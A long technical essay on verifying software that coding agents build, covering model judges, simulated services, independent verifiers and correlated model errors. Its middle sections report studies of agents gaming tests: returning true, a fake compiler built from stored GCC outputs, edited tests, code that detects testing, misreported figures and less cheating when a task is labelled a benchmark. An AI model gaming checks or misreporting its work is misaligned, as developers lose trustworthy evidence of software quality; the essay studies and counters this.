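StrongDM has published neither *g* nor *b* for its judge, but both figures are available for a related task, in which Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its own specifications. The model accepted 92% of the specifications that had passed every test case and 26% of those that had failed. Overall, it accepted 68% when 64% were right. These totals are close only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancelled out.

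A model judge can be useful for sorting even when its verdicts are unreliable. In Maaz and colleagues' bug hunt, the reports that a model rated highest described real bugs much more often than those in the broader sample. Ratings like these would help a team decide which runs people should read first, but they would not justify accepting a release on their own.

Model judges also tend to rate their own output above equally good work by others. This bias may have little effect when the judge is given only a record of which users could open which folders. The risk is greater when the software under test uses the same model as the judge, because the judge is then rating messages like those it would write itself.

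To calibrate a judge, a team needs human labels for runs of its own software. Two people should first label the same runs separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the scenario is too vague about what the user needs, and no judge can match both of them. The team can use some of the labels to improve the judge's instructions, but it has to measure the judge's error rates on different labels.

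Sampling from the current runs avoids having to assume that old error rates still apply. People label a random sample of accepted runs and a random sample of rejected ones, and the true rate is

p = q × (good share of accepted runs) + (1 − q) × (good share of rejected runs)

In the second column of the table, about 94% of accepted runs and 44% of rejected runs are good, so *p* is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.44, or about 89%. The team gets the right answer without knowing that the builder has learned to get bad runs accepted. With 100 accepted and 50 rejected runs labelled, the margin of error is still four or five points either way. The team has to repeat the labelling when the builder, the judge or the scenarios change, but this is much less work than reading the code.

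### When the simulated service is wrong

People who label runs can catch the judge's mistakes, but the record they read may be false. A simulated service is a program that encodes W, the assumption about the environment. If the simulated Google Drive closes a folder that the real one would leave open, a run can look perfect to everyone who examines it.

As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's full public documentation and had it imitate the service's API, the set of requests that other programs can send. Documentation rarely covers everything. Osmani, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that once a service has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whether or not the developers promised it.

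Taylor, who built the copies, also checked them with the most popular public client libraries, which are ready-made packages that programs use to talk to a service. He aimed for complete compatibility with these libraries, so the copies were tested with code written for the real service. But a library mostly needs replies in the right form. If the copy returns an empty list of folders where the real service would return three, the library may pass on the empty list without reporting an error.

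A copy of a service also has to store the effects of earlier requests. One Hacker News commenter had built 22 such copies for his own tests. Email was among the easier services to copy, because sending a message changes nothing in the sender's inbox. A file store is harder, because every change has to show up in later requests. An access system depends on this kind of stored state almost everywhere.

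The copies deliberately differ from the real services in accepting unlimited requests, so that the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. Software that sends far more requests than the real Slack allows could therefore pass every scenario and then stall under heavy use. The team also needs some scenarios in which the copy refuses requests as the real service would.

StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes comparing each copy with the live service until the team stops finding differences. This is differential testing with the real service as the reference. A tester can open a trial account, send the same sequence of requests to the copy and the live service, and compare the replies and stored data, ignoring details such as times and identifiers that are bound to differ. The sequences should include expired logins, deleted folders and repeated requests, because documentation tends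 to cover these cases least. Requests recorded from the released software are a good source of further sequences, since they show what it relies on.

If 3% of runs depend on something the copy gets wrong, a true rate of 94% on the copies could be anywhere from 91% to 97% on the real services. That three-point difference would understate the seriousness of an error in withdrawing access.

A copy can also become wrong when the real service changes. Suppose the real Drive starts taking an hour to revoke folder access after someone is removed from a group, while the copy still revokes it at once. Every scenario would still pass, but dismissed employees would keep their access for an hour, and nothing inside the simulation could reveal this. A former StrongDM customer, commenting in Hacker News' *Software factories and the agentic moment*, called staying in sync with other companies' products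 a fool's task and predicted constant breakage. Another commenter asked how the team dealt with such changes. StrongDM's description explains how a copy is made to match the real service, but not how it is kept up to date.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the comparison on a schedule and whenever the service announces a change or releases a new client library. The team should run a few scenarios against the live service every day. When a difference appears, the team has to correct the copy and rerun the scenarios for software it has already released. It therefore has to keep tracking six products that other companies control. Beckett, a production engineer at the company Crusoe, described the same difficulty when he wrote that a simulator's model of the process "becomes a problem in its own right".

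### One model in every role

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM uses the same class of technology to write the code and to decide whether it works. Human testing helps because the tester has different assumptions and makes different mistakes from the author. If one model does both jobs, that difference shrinks, and adding scenarios may not restore it. Commenters on Hacker News added that if an agent builds the simulated copy of a service wrongly, the test results will be wrong too.

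The worst case is when the same error affects the builder, the simulated Drive and the judge. For example, the error might be that removing someone from a group also ends her access to folders that colleagues have shared with her individually. The builder writes software that relies on this, the simulated Drive behaves accordingly, and the judge doesn't flag it. Satisfaction is 100%, but in the real service she can still open those folders.

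The best reply is that StrongDM's checks do not all come from models. Other people wrote the client libraries, and the live services behave the same way whether or not a model has predicted their behaviour correctly. According to StrongDM, people also define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. Judging the software is also easier than building it, because noticing that a dismissed employee can still open a folder takes less skill than writing software that prevents this.

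A judge built on another company's model may help, but it can still miss problems. In Sion and April's experiment, the verifier built on another company's model was the one that never raised the case of an empty retry key, even when it started from the specification.

Measurement could settle much of the disagreement. If the builder and the judge share blind spots, the judge will accept more bad runs, and comparing its verdicts with human labels will reveal this. If the builder and the simulator share a blind spot, comparing the simulator with the live service can expose it. StrongDM has described a way to do the second check but has published no results from either, so its case shows that a small team can build software this way but not how good the software is.

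Neither check will catch a mistake in the scenario itself. McCarthy's account includes a picture of a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft at least some of them. If a scenario for a departing employee ends when she loses access to the group's folders, a person who labels the run against that text will accept it too, even if the employee can still open folders that colleagues shared with her. To notice those folders, the labeller has to ask what the company needed when she left.

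## Stopping the builder from satisfying the checks instead of the purpose

StrongDM began storing scenarios outside the codebase after its agents passed narrow tests with `return true`. Any team that lets an agent work until the tests pass runs the same risk, because the agent can stop at any program that passes them.

### Why a passing test acts as a reward

Sion and April argue that the visible tests work as a reward, because any program that passes them ends the agent's loop, whether or not it satisfies the specification. The model may also bring habits from its training, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. The US standards agency NIST notes that developers who train models this way on software tasks have begun to encounter reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a solution that nobody intended.

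The programs that pass a finite set of tests far outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a function must say whether each year from 2001 to 2100 is a leap year. With 100 inputs and a yes-or-no answer for each, 2¹⁰⁰ functions are possible, and only one is right. Ten tests check ten of the answers and leave 90 unchecked, so 2⁹⁰ functions pass, more than a billion billion billion.

Nearly all of these are nonsense that no agent would write, so the count alone doesn't make a wrong program likely. But some wrong programs are easier to write than the right one. A function that returns true for every year divisible by 4 contains an ordinary mistake, and is wrong only for 2100, which is not a leap year. A function that stores the ten tested answers and returns false for every other year avoids the task, and is wrong for 19 years if five of the tested years were leap years. Both functions end the loop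 unless a test covers 2100.

### What SpecBench measured

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. They gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines for the data format JSON to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each program, they calculated the evaluation gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

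The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. For a database, they check separately that it can select rows, join two tables and group the results. A held-out test might combine all three in one query. The specification given to the agent states that people will use the features together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Tasks average 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode about 2,000 times. Visible scores were close to the maximum for every model, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but no model's gap was zero. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points under each of three methods for choosing which version of a program to improve next.

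The gap also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (their abstract says 28). Over the whole range of tasks, that comes to about 50 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

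The worst program was meant to be a C compiler, but it only looked up each input in a 2,900-line table and produced the stored answer. Codex had built the table by running the visible test programs through GCC. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

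The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the largest gaps often grew with more search. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up routines for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks where the visible score improved was 26 percentage points higher than the share where the hidden score improved after ten steps, and 58 points higher after 100.

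### Exploitation or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, because the held-out tests check only what the specification requires. But combining features is harder than getting each to work alone, so an honest builder that runs out of time or ability also leaves a gap. For example, if each feature works 98% of the time, independently of the others, then tests of single features pass 98% of the time, tests that need five features pass 90%, and tests that need 20 pass 67%. The gap grows with the size of the system even though the builder has not exploited the tests.

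Very large gaps need another explanation, and the programs themselves supply several:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 | It does not compile |
| C compiler, earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | It is unfinished |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Each feature has its own code, and the features share no record of the columns |
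| Carlini's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | It accepts invalid programs |

Only the stored answers are clearly an exploit. In the database, grouping by a column from a joined table failed because the grouping code did not recognize the column. Zhao and colleagues say this failure was not deliberate. When they sorted the generated programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features that worked only in isolation were much more common.

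The compiler that Carlini's agents wrote, which was not built for SpecBench, passed over 97% of the held-out tests that combine features in valid programs. Most of its failures came from programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs, so the agents had no reason to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

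A small gap can also be misleading. Some of the agents' C compilers had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests, so a team should look at the held-out score as well as the gap.

Three kinds of evidence would help separate exploitation from unfinished work. The most direct is a set of held-out tests that are no harder than the visible ones. A table of stored answers fails a new test of a single feature, but the database whose features work only in isolation should pass it. SpecBench's held-out tests mostly combine features, so the gap between its visible and held-out scores doesn't separate the two causes.

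A team can also show the builder some of the combined tests and see whether it does better on the rest. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had no reason to before. The gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several other tasks. These results are hard to interpret because the SQL database has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points, and because harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score.

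The third kind of evidence is in the code. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself prove reward hacking. Its monitor, a model that reads each solution alongside the tests, looks for values copied from the visible tests and fixed answers that could not work on other inputs. It would flag the stored list of leap years but not the divisibility rule.

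The software is broken whether the builder overlooked something or stored the answers to the tests, but the remedy differs. More visible tests can help with an oversight, whereas a builder that stores answers will store the new ones too.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the problem of interpretation by making tests that contradict the specification. They took 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 programming contest problems. They changed a single expected result in one version of each task, for example from 2 to 3, and added a test that contradicted an existing one in another version. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. An agent that followed these instructions would fail every task, so any pass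 showed that the agent had taken a shortcut.

OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76% of the repair tasks in which one expected result was wrong and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others left them alone and wrote code that detected when it was being tested or made any comparison return equal. Agents took shortcuts more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty does not explain the shortcuts.

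A model may pass a faulty test without being dishonest. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it followed the faulty test to keep older programs working, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented this reason or misread the task. Either way, the team gets software that does what the test requires instead of what the specification requires.

Results for 2026 models come mostly from other tests and are mixed. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April, took shortcuts on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, against 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report. In June the research organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. The cheating made METR's main measurement, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete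 in hours of skilled human work, almost useless. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives much lower figures for a different measure, the share of training episodes in which the model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and earned a reward for it. The rate was about 0.06% in a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. On tasks shared by several models, a model judge flagged 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Not every flagged attempt was improper, but the difference suggests that the low rate of success depends heavily on how well the developers blocked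 access to the answers.

By the end of the year, there were signs that new models were cheating less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative test on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

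But on a task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). In some of the runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made the cheating look like a false alarm. It also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary benchmark task.

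### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest measure is an instruction. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 took shortcuts more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues asked it to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. When they told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to fit the code to it, the rate was 1%. On the larger repair tasks, stricter wording only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%, so a team can't rely on instructions for the kind of work that most needs checking.

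Write protection stops a builder from deleting or weakening tests, but not from writing code to fit them. The harness should run its own copy of the tests, and the protection has to cover everything else that affects the verdict, such as the stored answers and the settings that select which tests run. Write protection worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests.

A builder that cannot change the tests also cannot correct a wrong one, so a shortcut may be the only way to finish. Zhong and colleagues therefore let agents end the task by asking for a person. This cut the share of contradictory repair tasks on which GPT-5 took a shortcut from 54% to 9%, with a small loss on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This approach also requires someone to answer each request, including the unnecessary ones.

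Hiding all the tests nearly eliminated successful shortcuts, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Visible tests help an honest builder find mistakes and settle details that the description leaves open. Most teams will want visible tests for the builder to use and held-out tests to judge the result. SpecBench's results suggest that the held-out tests should combine features, and Carlini's compiler shows that they should include invalid inputs. On small programs the held-out tests may find few errors, since the builders in Sion and April's three services wrote correct programs.

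When a held-out test fails, the builder needs information to fix the fault. Sion and April would give it a counterexample: the input, the observed behaviour and the broken guarantee. The builder does not receive the test's code, the general property behind it or a suggested repair. For the online shop, the counterexample would show only that retrying order 17 after a lost connection led to a second charge. The builder could still write a special case for order 17, so the verifier has to rerun the whole suite and try the same sequence with other orders and timings. Repairs take longer than when the builder can read the test.

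Allowing fewer attempts also gives the builder less opportunity to exploit the checks. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the average success rate on ordinary repair tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the rate of shortcuts on contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

Asking a model to look for cheating is less reliable. Two Claude models that read records of the shortcuts caught 86% to 89% of them on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. When the agents did this after every apparent improvement, the share of graphics tasks with reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59%, but on a set of optimisation problems it rose from 44% to 65%.

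Before using its tests, a team can also ask a strong agent to try to pass them without doing the work. Anthropic learned the value of this when it audited the training tasks in which models operate a computer through its screen, and found that about half rewarded shortcuts or left one available. Earlier checks had missed these shortcuts partly because the older models they relied on weren't capable enough to find them. Giving weaker models more computing time and better instructions helped them find more.

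A team can use impossible tasks to test whether the builder takes shortcuts. The team copies one of its own projects, changes one expected result so that it contradicts the specification, and gives the copy to the builder as ordinary work. If the builder reports success, the team knows that the builder takes shortcuts under these conditions. The tasks themselves need checking, because 8.8% of the single-change repair tasks that Zhong and colleagues generated turned out to be possible. The runs also cost money and produce no software. Even if the builder passes none of 50 such tasks, its true rate of passing them through shortcuts could still be as high as 6%.

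The alarm fails if the builder recognises it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings from Claude Mythos 5.2 linked a sense of being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made behaviour better or worse in tests than elsewhere. Tasks copied from a team's daily work are probably harder to recognise as tests than those in a published benchmark.

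### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out test loses some of its value whenever the builder learns its result. Suppose the builder of the leap-year function sees only how many of the other 90 years the function got right. The builder can change the function's answer for one year and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After 91 submissions the builder can store all 90 answers in the function, which makes the held-out tests as easy to satisfy as the visible ones.

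Giving the builder less detailed feedback slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the builder learns only whether it passed the whole suite, and each wrong program has an independent 1% chance of passing by luck. If the builder submits 20 different wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This can happen even if the builder isn't trying to cheat, because the process stops at the first program that passes.

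Statisticians have the same problem when they check many ideas against one set of reserved data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), showed by simulation that an analyst who repeatedly consults the reserved data can make a useless prediction rule look clearly better than chance. Their remedy compares each result on the open data with the result on the reserved data. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the open-data result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the reserved-data result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these disclosures, the reserved data can no longer be used for checking.

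A team can apply the same idea to tests by telling the builder nothing about the held-out suite while the two pass rates are close, and by counting how often it discloses anything. The mathematical guarantee does not carry over, because it assumes a random sample and a team chooses its tests by hand. One failed test for double charges may also matter more than 20 other failures.

A held-out test suite also stops being an independent check once its scores are used to choose between programs. The search program that selected a table of stored answers over a real compiler would have selected the compiler if it had compared held-out scores. But those scores would then have become the reward, and the team would have needed a third set of tests to judge the winner. Tests can also leak without any feedback. A builder may find them on a machine it can reach, and published tests may end up in the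 next model's training data.

Refreshing the suite is easiest when the tests are generated from rules. A property test can draw new orders, retries and timings for every run, so the builder can't pass by storing old answers. To pass reliably, the program has to follow the rule, which is enough unless the rule is too weak. Tests with fixed answers have to be replaced one at a time. Once the builder has been told about a failure, the team should move that test to the visible suite, where it still guards against the same fault, and write a new held-out test for the same requirement. The team can also keep a small final suite unused until it is ready to release. If the program fails that suite, the team should write another before trying again.

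New tests take effort to write and may contain mistakes, so it helps to know when the old ones are no longer reliable. To check, the team can write a few dozen new tests of the same kind and difficulty and run them on the current program. If it passes 97% of the old held-out tests and 85% of the new ones, the old score is probably about 12 points too high. With 40 new tests, the uncertainty is roughly 11 points either way, so a 12-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and detecting a smaller one would take many more tests.

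## Having a separate verifier, and measuring whether its checks would catch a fault

Even a builder that doesn't exploit its tests can write tests that miss its own mistakes. Suppose the agent building the online shop wrongly assumes that an order number is valid only within one login session. It writes code that recognises a repeated order number only within a session, and a test that retries a payment without logging out. The test passes. Then a customer's session expires during payment, and she logs in again, retries and pays twice. The test missed the fault because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the code, and further tests based on that assumption would miss it too.

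Suppose the agent correctly ties the number to the customer but tests it only within one session. The program works, but months later another agent ties the number to the session instead. Every test still passes, and customers start paying twice. Sion and April call this problem incomplete self-evidence. The builder can't discover the problem from its own results because its tests cover only the cases it came up with.

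### Four kinds of independence

Standards for critical software have long required someone other than the developer to check it. IEEE 1012, one such standard, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April adapt these to agents by dividing technical independence into independence of context and independence of model, and by replacing financial independence with independence of incentive.

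| Independence of | What it requires | How a team can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests | The builder writes the verifier's instructions and passes on its own misreading |
| Model | The verifier runs on a different model | Two products with different names use the same model |
| Management | The builder's loop cannot start, configure or stop the verifier | The builder reruns the verifier until it reports no faults |
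| Incentive | The verifier gains nothing when the builder succeeds | The team rewards the verifier for releases that go out on time |

The verifier also reports faults without repairing them, because if it wrote repairs, it would have to check its own work.

### Checks written before and after reading the code

Sion and April divide the verifier's work into two phases. In the first, the verifier writes tests without seeing the code. It works from the specification, the approved Verification Contract and the program's public interface, which lists the requests the program accepts and the form of its replies. For the shop, one test might place an order, log out, log in again and retry. The team then freezes these tests so that the verifier cannot adjust them to fit the program.

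After that, the verifier may read the code but not change it. If the code discards order numbers after 24 hours, for example, the verifier can test a retry after 25 hours, which it had no particular reason to try before. It can also plant small faults in copies of the program and write tests for any that its existing tests miss. Tests written from the specification check whether the program does what it should, and these later tests cover risks that come from how the builder wrote it.

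### What a separate verifier caught

Sion and April used three small Python services to test whether separate verifiers catch more faults than a builder's own tests. They wrote the one for documents and payments themselves. Two models that played no other part in the study, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the specifications, hidden tests and faults for a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. Each of the 46 seeded faults was a local change to a correct reference program, and the changed program still passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

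Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The same model in a fresh context and GPT-5.5, from another provider, then each acted as a verifier. A set of tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its valid tests failed on the faulty program. The table gives the percentage of seeded faults detected over the five runs.

| Tests by | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17 faults) | Equipment loans (15 faults) | Average |
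|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, with the code from the start | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same-model verifier that worked in both phases detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did and one less often, and the two tied on the other 34. If they had been equally good, a split this uneven would have occurred about 0.6% of the time (corrected p = 0.006). Seven of the 11 faults were in the room-booking service, so the result does not depend only on faults that Sion and April designed. The verifier made no difference on equipment loans, where it and the builder's tests both detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

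The faults on which the builder and verifier differed resemble the shop's problem with sessions. In the documents service, a retry key and the marker that records a user's place in a long list both belong to the user. The builder implemented both correctly every time but never tested whether they survived a new login. In all five runs, its tests therefore missed the two seeded faults that tied them to the session instead of the user. The verifier caught these faults six times out of ten.

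A fresh context may not explain the whole improvement. The verifier also did extra work, using about 126,000 tokens per service across both phases. When it could see the code, it also received up to six planted faults that its tests had missed, while the builder got no such help with its own tests. The verifier that saw only the specification gives the cleanest comparison, because it received no planted faults and still reached 90.6%.

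The figures also give only modest support for writing tests before seeing the code. The verifier that had the code from the start reached 93.7%, close to the 95.4% reached with both phases. With both phases combined, only the specification-first tests caught 27 of the fault-and-run pairs, only the later tests caught seven, and both sets caught 186. But the verifier writing the later tests could see the earlier ones and had little reason to repeat them. A better reason to start from the specification is that the verifier then asks about points left open, such as the empty retry key.

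The verifier from the other provider did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none (corrected p = 0.0005). The study used only one model from each provider, so we can't tell whether this came from a difference in ability or from something else about the pairing. Still, choosing a different provider doesn't guarantee better checks.

### When the checks reject a correct program

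All 15 of the builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test, so the study could measure how often a verifier would block a correct release, but not how often it would block a faulty one. Under a rule that blocks any program that fails any test, the same-model verifier's tests from both phases blocked 14 of the 15.

Of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid, 282 failed because of a fault in the test harness. It called every test function without arguments, so tests written to run on a list of inputs crashed on every program, including the reference. One builder identified the cause when it received these failures as counterexamples, and it left its program unchanged. Sion and April later ran the affected tests correctly, without asking any model for new ones.

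| Tests by | Genuine false oracles | Correct programs blocked at first | Blocked after the harness was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 0.6% of tests | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, specification only | 1.9% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, with the code from the start | 1.0% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 0.7% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Other provider, both phases | 2.3% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

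The defect had also lowered the verifiers' detection rates, because Sion and April had excluded the tests that crashed. With those tests running, the same-model verifier caught 221 of 230 fault-and-run pairs, the other provider's verifier caught 200, and the builder's tests caught 196.

Even a low rate of false oracles can block many programs. If each test independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test. Whether a wrong test blocks a program also depends on what the program does where the specification leaves a choice. This may be why the other provider's verifier blocked nothing after the fix, even though it had the highest rate of false oracles.

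When Sion and April removed every test that failed on the reference, the same-model verifier still blocked two correct programs. The tests that blocked them required the service to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded. The specification did not settle whether it should, but the reference accepted such passwords, so the tests looked valid. A team without a reference program needs to see which tests the builder disputes and why, so a person can compare them with the specification.

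Sion and April conclude that a harness should reject tests it cannot run instead of reporting them as failures. A harness that skips tests and reports success is more dangerous than one that reports false failures, because it blocks no work and so no builder complains. Similarly, a broken monitor can make running software look healthy. A team can catch skipped tests the same way it catches comparisons that never run, by giving the harness a program known to be wrong.

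### Programs written apart that fail together

People hoped for the same benefit from independence long before coding agents existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority output. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

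*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

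The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would have been expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a line, which is true if the angle at one point is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked only one of these angles.

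Knight and Leveson suggested that the programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They concluded that the reliability of N-version programming could be much lower than the independence assumption predicts, but not that the method was useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

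*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification, using five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. There were 210 pairs in which both programs failed on some inputs. In 121 of these, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 they came from different agents.

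Most of the shared failures involved finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is very large, but the smallest one is only as wide as the distance between the two end points. The mistake often remained when a different agent or language was used.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But much of the difference comes from one program with 10,469 failures, without which the average for single programs would have been about 173. All the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests then ran without a failure, so a team that had chosen Codex would have gained nothing from voting. The team could not have known this from the entry tests, though, because every program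 had passed them.

### How much a different model adds

What matters for a pair of verifiers is how often both miss the same fault. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the verifiers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

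The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. In the examples below, the first verifier misses 10% of faults. The correlation of 0.36 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family, and 0.26 is their average for pairs from different families.

| Second verifier | It misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
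| Independent and equally good | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family, equally good | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally good | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, twice as good | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Different family, half as good | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |

A second verifier from a different model family helps if it is equally good, but being weaker can easily cancel that advantage. This could explain why the other provider's verifier did poorly in Sion and April's study, although that study did not measure the correlation.

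Gorbett and colleagues measured their correlations in 15 open models judging whether statements were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse. The correlation could be higher or lower for finding faults in programs, which is a different task.

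Programming results show a clearer benefit from mixing models, but mixing did not beat the best single model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 contest problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models solved 97% of the problems for which its programs had passed a basic screen, while the strongest single model solved 98%.

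Models that judge text have similar problems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on the other two.

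Combining more models cannot remove errors that all of them make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a pool got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Every model in the pool failed on 7.9% of the programming tasks, so no method that selects one of the models' answers could have solved more than 92.1% of them.

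Evidence on whether better models share more errors is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. However, the first study measured whether models chose the same wrong answer to a question, while the second measured whether their programs failed the same tests.

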